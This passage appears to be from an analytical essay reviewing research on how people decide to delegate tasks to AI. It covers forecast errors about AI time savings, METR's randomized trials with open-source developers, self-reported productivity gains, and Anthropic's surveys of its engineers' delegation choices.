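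Real consequences might also change the effect of raising the stakes, and not necessarily in the same direction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, reanalysed three experiments comparing real with hypothetical choices. The bias in average answers was often a poor guide to the bias in a treatment's effect, and the two sometimes had opposite signs. Even a good estimate of how far real consequences would shift the 3.46 rate would not show whether the rate still doubled from low to high stakes.

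The exact figure of 3.46 may also depend on the numbers participants saw. Enjoyment ran from −100 to 100 and accuracy differences from −35 to 35. Someone who treated the ends of the two ranges as equally important would trade 100/35, or about 2.9, points of enjoyment for one point of accuracy, not far from 3.46. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ranges matter by asking people to rank work contracts. Widening the range of pay or effort made no detectable difference when contracts had only those two features. When contracts had four features, or people had to hurry, people gave more weight to whichever feature varied more.

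The managers' task was simple and unhurried, which is reassuring, but other researchers have found range effects in simple choices too. Collins and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 39 people saw the sliders without the numbers, and the exchange rate did not change significantly. But the follow-up used the same ranges, so it does not rule out a range effect. The comparison between low and high stakes is more reliable than the figure of 3.46, because participants saw the same ranges at every level of stakes.

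### Someone else's enjoyment

The managers in these experiments were choosing for a stranger, and they may be willing to give up a different amount of accuracy for enjoyment in their own work. An accountant who hands over her invoices is relieved of her own boredom, which could make her accept more errors, but she may also have to answer for those errors, which could make her accept fewer.

Managers in real workplaces also have to guess what their staff enjoy, while the participants were told. Sangah Bae, a management researcher, and a co-author studied how managers hand out extra tasks. According to Northeastern Global News' *The downside of managers relying too heavily on ‘intrinsically motivated’ workers* (2026), 55% of managers with two direct reports gave such tasks to the one they thought enjoyed the job more. In a laboratory version, 74% did so, even though the extra task reduced the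 employee's chance of a bonus. Managers expected extra work to lower job satisfaction by 0.2 points, but motivated employees reported a drop of a full point. The abstract of the researchers' paper, *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees*, attributes the pattern to a "naïve belief" that people who like their jobs will like the additional task too. A manager who is willing to give up accuracy for her staff's comfort could therefore still misjudge which tasks to spare them.

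### When nobody can misjudge the AI

Collins and colleagues told participants the accuracy difference, so nobody could overestimate or underestimate the AI. When people gave a project to the less accurate worker, they generally did so knowingly. People can therefore delegate too much to AI out of effort aversion or sympathy, even when they haven't misjudged its accuracy. But the experiments cannot show how often workers make this choice deliberately on the job, because they rarely have an accuracy figure there.

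A worker who dislikes a task may wrongly delegate it if she also underestimates how much more accurate she is than the AI. Suppose she is 20 points more accurate on a low-stakes task that she finds 40 points less enjoyable than her usual work, and that she would trade accuracy for her own enjoyment at the rate participants used for strangers. At that rate, her dislike justifies giving up only 13.5 points of accuracy, so she should keep the task. But if she thinks the gap is only 10 points, she will delegate it. If she enjoyed the task as much as her usual work, the same mistake would not change her decision, because she would still believe she was more accurate than the AI.

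## Forecast errors on simple tasks

Collins and colleagues told participants to assume that the employee and the AI would take equally long, but at work people have to estimate the time themselves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,691 American adults to test how well people do this. The experiments extend the smaller study by Yu and colleagues from the first section, using the same AI model, GPT-4o, and similar tasks.

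### Tasks and groups

The 24 tasks came in 12 pairs, each with an easy and a difficult version. "Difficult" is relative, since people could do every task alone in under five minutes. These are four of the pairs from the larger study:

| Kind of task | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Give another word for "enjoy" | Give five other words for "enjoy" |
| Processing information | Summarise a 50-word passage in one sentence | Summarise a 200-word passage in one sentence |
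| Following a procedure | Add 27 and 56 | Add seven numbers |
| Creating content | Write a one-sentence review of a water bottle | Write five sentences covering its pros, cons and alternatives |

In the main experiment, 600 people predicted how much time and effort tasks would take them, both alone and with help. Some imagined help from AI, and others from a highly intelligent fellow participant. A group of 1,001 then did four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page. Those with AI had to send it at least one message, and a hidden timer recorded how long everyone took.

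The researchers used separate groups because people who have studied a task to forecast it will probably do it faster afterwards. However, 307 people took part in both groups. The researchers compared only the groups' averages, not each person's forecast with their own performance, so the results can't show how many people were wrong or by how much.

### The two illusions

Let t_H be the average time a task takes a person working alone and t_A the average time with AI, with a hat marking predictions. A speedup illusion occurs when the predicted saving is larger than the actual one:

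t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A.

Yu and colleagues define an "offloading illusion" in the same way for effort, E:

Ê_H − Ê_A > E_H − E_A.

Yu and colleagues measured effort with a version of the NASA Task Load Index. The standard form uses a weighted average of six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They left out physical demand and took a plain average of the other five, each rated on a seven-point scale. So their effort score also reflects how rushed, successful and stressed people felt.

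| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved by AI** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved by AI** | **0.90 points** | **0.62 points** |

People expected AI to save about seven times as much time as it did. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds per task, which was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.07). Someone who delegated twenty such tasks a day would expect to save almost 19 minutes but would save two and a half.

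Nearly all of the error in the time forecasts came from those for working with AI, which were 42.9 seconds too low. Forecasts for working alone were only 5.3 seconds too high. The smaller study found the same pattern. People predicted that AI would save 68.5 seconds, and their forecasts for working with AI were 57.8 seconds too low.

People overestimated the effort of working alone by 0.30 points, but their forecasts for working with AI were right on average. They underestimated how mentally demanding the tasks would be with AI and overestimated how stressful they would be, and these errors cancelled out. As a result, people overestimated how much effort AI would save. AI did reduce effort, most of all on the ratings for mental demand and hard work, which fell by almost a full point.

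People expected a clever stranger to save them about 11 seconds, much less than they expected from AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that the speedup illusion is specific to AI. But they never timed anyone working with a human helper, so they can't say whether that forecast was more accurate than the one for AI.

### Where the time goes

Working with AI took 86.2 seconds on average, of which people spent 48.7 on prompting and 37.6 on reading and using the reply. Prompting alone took longer than people had predicted for the whole task, even though 41% of the prompts were copied straight from the instructions. People who copied took 66 seconds on average with AI, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompts.

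Under the first section's decision rule, people were about right on T, here the time a task takes alone, but underestimated C, the time spent prompting and checking, by half. This error matters more when C is close to T. If the accountant expected prompting and checking for her monthly commentary to cost $10 and it cost $20, delegating would still leave the firm $10 better off. But on a task that takes a minute, C can be as large as T, so the same proportional error can turn an expected gain into a loss.

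People expected AI to make them faster on the easy tasks, but they took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 seconds alone. If easy and difficult tasks count equally, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the difficult ones, close to the 26 seconds in the smaller study. The longer water-bottle review took 89 seconds less with AI, while naming the colour made by mixing white and black took 35 seconds longer.

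Reading the AI's answer can take longer than writing the prompt when the answer is hard to follow. In one problem in the smaller study, participants were given an argument about rain, sun and a rainbow and had to produce a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. GPT-4o tended to give long replies in formal logic notation, and one participant asked it for something simpler. People had predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes on this problem, but it added almost two minutes. They spent 114 seconds longer on the reply than on the prompt.

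Yu and colleagues suggest in the smaller study that people confuse saving effort with saving time, so a task that feels easy also seems short. Forecasters may instead have pictured only part of the process. They would have forecast about 38 seconds if they had left out the prompting and about 49 if they had left out the reading. The actual forecast was between these, at 43 seconds. Neither explanation has been tested.

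### Stated and actual use

In another experiment, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chat window if they wanted. They used AI on 47% of tasks. The forecasters, who had said how they would prefer to do each task, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for easy tasks (38% against 20%) than for difficult ones (57% against 46%). Almost no forecaster wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who did that task used AI.

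Yu and colleagues interpret this as people not realising how much they use AI. The evidence does not fully support that, because the forecasters stated a preference and did not predict their own behaviour. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, so someone who worked out an answer and then asked the AI to confirm it would count as a user, even if they truthfully said they preferred to work alone. The chat window was right below the answer box, which made it unusually convenient. In the third experiment, which had a similar layout, one participant wrote, "I used AI because it was there."

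### Why effort rose when people chose AI

When the researchers assigned people to use AI, it lowered the effort rating from 2.36 to 1.74. When people could choose whether to use it, those who did reported slightly more effort (2.11) than those who worked alone (1.99). Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that AI made the tasks harder.

The likely explanation is that people used AI on the tasks they found hard. Suppose someone who is bad at arithmetic would rate the effort of doing a sum at 2.7, and someone who is good at it would rate it at 2.0. The first person uses AI, which lowers her rating to 2.1, and the second works alone. Comparing the two would suggest that AI adds 0.1 points of effort, when it removed 0.6 for the person who used it.

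The averages are consistent with people keeping the tasks they found easy and giving AI the harder ones. Once people could choose, the average rating for working alone fell from 2.36 to 1.99, while the rating for working with AI rose from 1.74 to 2.11. In the third experiment, people who found the tasks difficult were also more likely to use AI. Double-checking may also have raised the rating for working with AI, since doing a task and then consulting the AI takes extra work.

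Comparing people assigned to use AI with people assigned to work alone is therefore the better way to see how AI affects effort. The choice/no-choice method, which psychologists use to study mental arithmetic, would settle the question. As *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* describes it, the same people solve some problems however they like and others with a strategy the experimenter imposes, so researchers can see how much effort each strategy takes for the people who would have chosen it.

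Selection also complicates the finding that AI slowed people down on easy tasks. The ten-second loss is an average over everyone assigned to use AI, including people who already knew the answer. A person who can't think of an Olympic medallist may well save time by asking AI. The people who chose AI could have been right to expect it to save them time more often than the average suggests.

### From one use to the next

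In their third experiment, Yu and colleagues found no sign that experience corrects these forecasts. They assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

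Participants who started with AI later used it more than the questionnaire group did, while those who started alone did not use it less. This held whether the first tasks were easy or difficult, so seeing AI help with something hard does not fully explain the increase. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, using AI first almost certainly caused the increase. How long the effect lasts is unknown, since participants chose whether to use AI again right after the first tasks. The effect might be simple inertia, as one participant explained that they were "already using the chatbot".

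People who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues describe this as a worsening of the speedup illusion. The difference was modest, though, and both groups still tended to agree, correctly, that these tasks were faster to do alone. The groups did not differ in their beliefs about effort.

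Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI distorts beliefs about its speed, and those beliefs lead to more use. The experiment supports only part of this. Participants rated the speed of AI after choosing whether to use it on the last two tasks, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice. Experience might also fail to correct people for a simpler reason. Someone who does a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, and because the timer was hidden, these participants didn't know how long it took with AI either. Both those who used AI and those who didn't commonly said they chose their way because it was faster.

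### Dislike of thinking and predicted savings

Yu and colleagues also tested whether people who dislike thinking expect larger savings, using a questionnaire that measures need for cognition. The questionnaire originally had 34 statements, and a later version had 18. Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) cut it to six in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* and validated the short version with samples from the United States and Britain.

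Two of the six statements express a dislike of thinking. The scoring method on PsyToolkit, a site for psychological questionnaires, is to reverse the answers to those two before averaging all six, so that an average of 1 means a person does not like deep thinking and 5 means they like it. Yu and colleagues scored the larger study the same way.

People who disliked thinking predicted larger time savings. The researchers write in their main text that need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, "positively predicts" the expected saving, but "positively" appears to be a slip. The appendix gives a coefficient of −5.41, meaning that each extra point of need for cognition went with a predicted saving about five seconds smaller. The negative sign matches both the scoring and the researchers' own conclusion.

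The coefficients for the two dislike statements were also negative in the smaller study, but Yu and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the answers first. If they did, the result supports the same conclusion. If they used the raw answers, people who disliked thinking predicted smaller savings, and the two studies contradict each other.

Even in the larger study, the effect is small. Forecasts from two people two points apart on the five-point scale would differ by about 11 seconds, while the average forecast was wrong by 48 seconds. The analysis also combined predictions about AI with predictions about a human helper, so the effect may reflect hopes about help in general.

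A larger predicted saving is not necessarily a larger error. If people who dislike thinking are slower at these tasks on their own, AI would save them more time, and their forecasts could be no worse than anyone else's. Yu and colleagues could not check this because they did not compare each person's forecast with that person's own times.

Need for cognition also did not predict who used AI when it was optional, even though it was linked to people's forecasts of how much time they would save. General optimism about AI did predict use, but it was unrelated to those forecasts. These results are poor support for the idea that people who dislike thinking delegate more because they overestimate the time they will save.

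### From short tasks to whole jobs

Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but that may matter less on these tasks than it seems. In the smaller study, the model took about three seconds to reply, so a faster one could hardly have saved more time. A better model might write answers that are quicker to read, but people would still have to tell it what they wanted. Building the AI into their document or spreadsheet would reduce prompting time more than a better model would.

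The participants were recruited online and had little at stake in their answers. Yu and colleagues discarded wrong and careless answers, which removed 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. The times therefore cover only tasks done correctly and with care, and they don't reflect a possible small advantage of AI in quality. Workers accountable for the result would have more reason to check it, which could make using AI even slower, and they might also think harder about whether to use AI.

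The length of the tasks is a bigger obstacle to applying the results at work. Spending 49 seconds on a prompt can cancel the time saved on a one-minute task but hardly matter on a two-hour one. Many workers do report large savings. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week, while 9% of workers put the saving at eight hours or more.

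Those figures are workers' own estimates, and the third experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can judge how fast AI is, even after using it. Forecasts can also be wrong for longer tasks. Yu and colleagues cite a trial in which professional programmers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

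## Forecast errors among experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran that trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They chose 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and each task took about two hours.

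### Forecasts and results

The developers first forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. Unlike Yu and colleagues, who mostly compared separate groups, Becker and colleagues had forecasts and results from the same people.

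| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| **Measured change** | **+19%** (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, even though they had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. Neither they nor the economists had to do the tasks, so relief at avoiding tedious work can't explain their optimism. Mistaken beliefs about what AI can do can evidently be enough to cause errors this large.

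*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the developers' error at 43 percentage points and calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers expected. Nearly all of that error came from their forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI, as it did on Yu and colleagues' one-minute tasks. The trial's reported averages imply that tasks without AI took about 100 minutes, close to the forecast of 106. Tasks with AI took about 135 minutes, compared with a forecast of 87.

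Those averages suggest a slowdown of about a third, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly bigger. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI. Including F makes the regression compare tasks the developer expected to take equally long without AI. The proportional change in time when AI was allowed is e^β − 1, or 0.19.

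The interval only just excludes zero, and 16 people is a small sample, but the result held up in several checks. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a 25% slowdown when they measured time by the length of the recordings and 24% when they used the times developers reported. Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI. One of the other four, Quentin Anthony, was 38% faster, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He said that developers treat AI "more like a magic bullet" than a tool. Individual results are very noisy, though, because each developer completed only about 15 tasks.

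### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues count the developers' optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, because developers who wanted to work fast could have stopped using AI if they had known it was slowing them down. The other causes were the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's lack of the unwritten knowledge that developers relied on, and its low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor suggested, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all its work.

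The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable screen recordings. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, plus time writing prompts, and they were idle somewhat more. The recordings can't prove which activity caused the delay, because a developer who spends ten minutes checking AI code might have needed twenty to write it. The evidence for the five causes also comes from interviews, surveys and comparisons between small groups of tasks, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative.

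Becker and colleagues were unsure whether developers were also trading speed for ease. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and the researchers doubt that misjudging its speed was the only reason. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, supports that doubt. Engineers' satisfaction with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, correlated only weakly with the time they said it saved them (r = 0.34). Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite reporting that it saved them only half an hour a week.

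The developers thought AI had saved them time, so even if it made the work easier, they weren't knowingly accepting a 19% slowdown in exchange. A developer who knew about the slowdown might still happily accept it for more pleasant work.

### Average savings and rankings

The developers were bad at forecasting how much time AI would save them on average, but they seem to have been better at ranking tasks by how much time it would save. The larger the saving they predicted for a task, the smaller the slowdown, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a saving of a third or more.

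Ranking tasks correctly by how much time AI would save can improve delegation even when every forecast is too optimistic. Suppose a developer overestimates the time AI saves by 43 percentage points on every task. She predicts savings of 60%, 40% and 10% on three tasks, so she uses AI for all of them. But AI saves only 17% on the first and makes the other two take 3% and 33% longer. If she learned her average error, she could subtract it from her forecasts and use AI only for the first task. Someone whose forecasts were right on average but who ranked tasks at random could not correct them this way.

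The evidence on whether developers could rank tasks by how much AI would help comes from small groups of tasks that the trial was not designed to compare. More precise evidence shows that they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. These correlations don't show that developers knew where AI would help most, because someone who wrongly assumed that AI cut a quarter off every task could have achieved similar ones.

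Familiarity may have helped the developers rank tasks by how useful AI would be. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they knew well, and they said AI helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. When AI was allowed, task time changed by an estimated −18% for returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new developers (−15% to +9%).

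Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish a speedup. METR believes, based partly on conversations with participants, that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. But it considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of that increase, and thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup. The update gives no average forecast for the second trial, so it can't show whether developers had become better calibrated.

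METR doubts the estimates mainly because more developers than before refused to take part, since they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably expected more from AI than those who took part, so the trial may have missed the people AI helps most.

The developers who did take part chose which tasks to submit, which can also bias the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, an average of 27.5%. If she submits a task, there is an even chance she will have to do it without AI. She is reluctant to risk that on the tasks AI would halve, so she submits only one of those, along with the five on which it saves little. Apart from chance, METR's trial would then find an average saving of 12.5%. That is correct for the six tasks she submitted, but random assignment can't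 correct for the four she left out.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks the withheld tasks were only a minority of the total.

Some developers failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on tasks that were taking longer than expected, the remaining times without AI would be too short, making AI look worse. This was not much of a problem in the first trial, where developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. By the second trial, many were using coding agents, which can work for a while on their own. Developers often switched to something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken them.

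### Why developers withheld tasks

Developers might have withheld tasks because AI was especially good at them or because they disliked doing them by hand. The withheld tasks make METR's estimates too low only if the first reason applied to at least some of them. In the example, if the developer had withheld four tasks because she hated them, and AI would have saved 12.5% on those too, the trial's estimate would have been right for all ten.

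The remarks METR published fit both reasons. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, adding, "I will feel so painful" if the coin flip ruled out AI. The pain seems to come mainly from the extra 18 hours. Another said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old way, and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is slower, but the developer was also describing a habit that had made the old way harder to bear. A third, invited back from the first trial, didn't mention speed but was torn between helping the research and using AI, which they "really like".

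METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. At $50 an hour, the 20-hour task would have paid $1,000 by hand and $100 with AI. A developer who turns down the extra $900 either values those 18 hours at more than $50 each or finds the work unpleasant enough to want extra pay for it. The pay cut came as AI was improving, so the trial can't separate these explanations. It would have helped to ask developers how much they would dislike doing each task by hand, including the tasks they withheld.

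METR thinks developers withheld tasks mainly because they expected AI to save more time than before. In the first trial, though, developers' expectations were wrong by 43 points on average. METR's inference can still hold if developers can tell which tasks AI saves the most time on, because they would then tend to withhold those tasks, even if they overestimate the savings on all of them.

### Tasks with large predicted savings

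METR published the data from the second trial, so others could check whether AI helped most on the tasks where developers expected it to. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer estimated an overall speedup of 6%. On tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, the speedup was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest.

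The reanalysis only weakly supports the idea that developers can rank tasks. It gives no confidence intervals, and METR's interval for the new developers was 24 points wide, so a 7-point gap between two groups of tasks could easily be chance. The writer first tried the predicted saving in minutes directly and got odd results, then chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the gap larger. The cutoff also mixes large savings with long tasks, since a 20% saving on a five-hour task qualifies but an 80% saving on a one-hour task doesn't.

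Even if the 12% figure is right, adding similar tasks to the trial would not change the overall estimate much. If a third of all tasks were missing and AI sped those up by 12%, the average speedup would rise from 6% to 8%. Selection could hide a large speedup only if the withheld tasks were much better suited to AI than the submitted ones, as the 20-hour task may have been. The writer also estimated that the speedup could be 20% after allowing for missing tasks and developers, but describes this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards high speedups. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data.

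### Self-reported speedups in 2026

Technical workers have since reported much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, depending on the wording of the question.

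Someone can give both answers without contradicting herself, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a separate note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours writing four documents and four pieces of code. AI halves the time per piece of code but doesn't help with documents, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code in the same eight hours. Her old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, which makes the gain look like 50%. If she values a balance of documents and code, the increase in value lies somewhere between. (With METR's formula for value, the square root of documents times pieces of code, it is 41%.)

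When asked how much AI helps, a worker who thinks about today's tasks will tend to give the higher figure. The gap can become very large if she does things only because AI has made them quick, such as building a dashboard nobody needs. METR's ranking of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. If they don't, they may shift their time towards tasks on which AI saves little time.

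The survey gives other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so both findings could be true, but the trial shows that such estimates can get even the direction of the effect wrong. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

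METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the earlier trials, though they may have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less. If METR is right, learning about other people's errors can help workers estimate more accurately even when their own experience doesn't.

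Another METR analysis shows that self-reports can also be lower than other estimates. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 records of coding sessions would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with the time its staff had spent. The seven staff members seemed to finish the tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. Several of them also estimated their own speedups, and all their figures were lower than the model-based ones. But the model usually overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and the records covered only tasks that people had chosen to give to AI. METR therefore treats its figures as rough upper limits on the true gains.

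METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also piloted a way to stop participants from withholding tasks, by giving everyone the same program to speed up in eight hours of working time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure how much time either saves over working by hand.

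## What engineers and other users delegate, and how often it succeeds

METR's developers left only scattered remarks about why they wanted AI for some tasks. Anthropic asked its own staff more systematically (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff working with Claude Code, its coding agent.

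On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean not checking the work at all, and others to mean checking it only lightly.

### Reasons for delegating

The interviewees generally gave Claude tasks with one or more of six features. The table lists these features alongside the first section's decision rule, T − C − (1 − r)L > 0, where T stands for time saved, C for prompting and checking, r for reliability, and L for the loss from an error.

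| Feature of the task | Example from the interviews | Effect in the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Work that takes much less effort to validate than to create | Lower C, and fewer errors slip through |
| Low stakes | Throwaway debugging or research code | Lower L |
| Self-contained | A component that hardly depends on the rest of the project | Higher r |
| Unfamiliar but simple | Routine Linux problems, for someone who doesn't know Linux well | Higher T |
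| Quicker to prompt than to do | Not bothering with Claude for tasks under 10 minutes | T larger than C |
| Repetitive or boring | Using Claude less, the more exciting the task | None |

These engineers seem to delegate sensibly, since five of the six features make delegation more likely to be worthwhile. Easy checking is especially useful. If an engineer catches every error and then does the task herself, she loses only the time she had hoped to save, so L equals T and the rule reduces to rT > C. If a three-hour task takes 20 minutes to prompt and check, delegating it saves time on average as long as the AI succeeds more than 11% of the time. Someone who picks tasks she can check quickly therefore doesn't need to know precisely how reliable the AI is.

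The engineers also sensibly kept strategy and the design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation. Respondents reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning. The engineer who skipped Claude for tasks under 10 minutes was more careful than many participants in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, who often used AI on one-minute tasks.

The engineers also seem to have delegated more as Claude improved. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code records that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Staff intervened less, sending an average of 4.1 messages per record, down from 6.2. But teams may have started using Claude Code for different work, and the shares do not show the total amount of each kind of work.

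### Work the engineers would not have enjoyed

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said that, on average, they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. The figure is approximate because the answer choices were bands 20 percentage points wide. There is also no comparison figure, because the survey had no question about how much of their other work people disliked.

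Without knowing how much of all their work people disliked, we can't tell whether they were steering unpleasant tasks towards Claude. If Claude was involved in 59% of the work and people would have disliked 44% of that, then about 26% of all their work was disliked work done with Claude. Suppose they disliked 30% of their work overall. They would then dislike only about 10% of the work they did without Claude, so they would be steering unpleasant tasks towards it. If they disliked 50% overall, they would dislike about 59% of the work they did without Claude, and would be keeping more than their share of the unpleasant tasks.

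Some of the disliked work was also new. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including documentation, testing and small repairs that people had put off. Even if they would have disliked all of this new work, at least 17% of Claude-assisted work was disliked work that someone would have done anyway.

Boredom can be a good reason to delegate a task the worker would otherwise put off. One engineer who felt a lot of resistance to a task found it easier to start a conversation with Claude about it. The decision rule compares delegating a task only with doing it oneself, so it doesn't account for this benefit.

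Dull tasks may also be easy to check, in which case an engineer could honestly give either reason for delegating them. To separate the two reasons, researchers would need to compare dull tasks that are hard to check, such as updating hundreds of settings where a mistake could stay hidden for months, with absorbing tasks that are easy to check, such as speeding up an algorithm that already has good tests. If engineers delegated the settings and kept the algorithm, dislike of dull work would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic did not make this comparison or count how many interviewees gave each reason.

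### How far to trust the engineers' account

The engineers were describing their own decisions, and they may have favored respectable reasons such as "easy to check" over ones like "I hate writing tests". They did admit to boredom, so they didn't hide every unflattering reason. But the survey's first question asked for their names, and their employer sells Claude. Of the 207 people the researchers messaged directly, 31% responded, and keen users may have been more willing to take part. Staff at an AI company also get new models early and can learn from colleagues who build them, so they probably judge AI better than most workers do.

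Delegating to Claude didn't always save time. Answers about time spent clustered at the two extremes, and some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Most of them said they had to clean up Claude's code or understand code they hadn't written. Others had used Claude to test more thoroughly or to persist with problems they would once have abandoned, so their extra time may have been well spent.

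Anthropic suggests that its staff may report gains because they are skilled at choosing what to delegate, which it says METR's trial did not account for. However, when METR's developers could choose whether to use AI on a task, they were slower on average. Anthropic's engineers may well have chosen better, but a survey of their own impressions can't establish that.

### Success in usage records

Records of what people asked AI to do, and how it turned out, avoid some of these problems. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used records from November 2025, some from the chatbot Claude.ai and others from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers had Claude read the anonymised transcripts and judge how long each task would have taken a person, how difficult it was and whether Claude had succeeded.

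Claude generally succeeded, but less often on tasks that would have taken a person longer. A summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), reports that it succeeded on 66% of tasks requiring a college-level education. It sped up those tasks by a factor of 12, compared with 9 for tasks at high-school level. According to The Decoder, the same report roughly halved Anthropic's forecasts of AI's effect on productivity.

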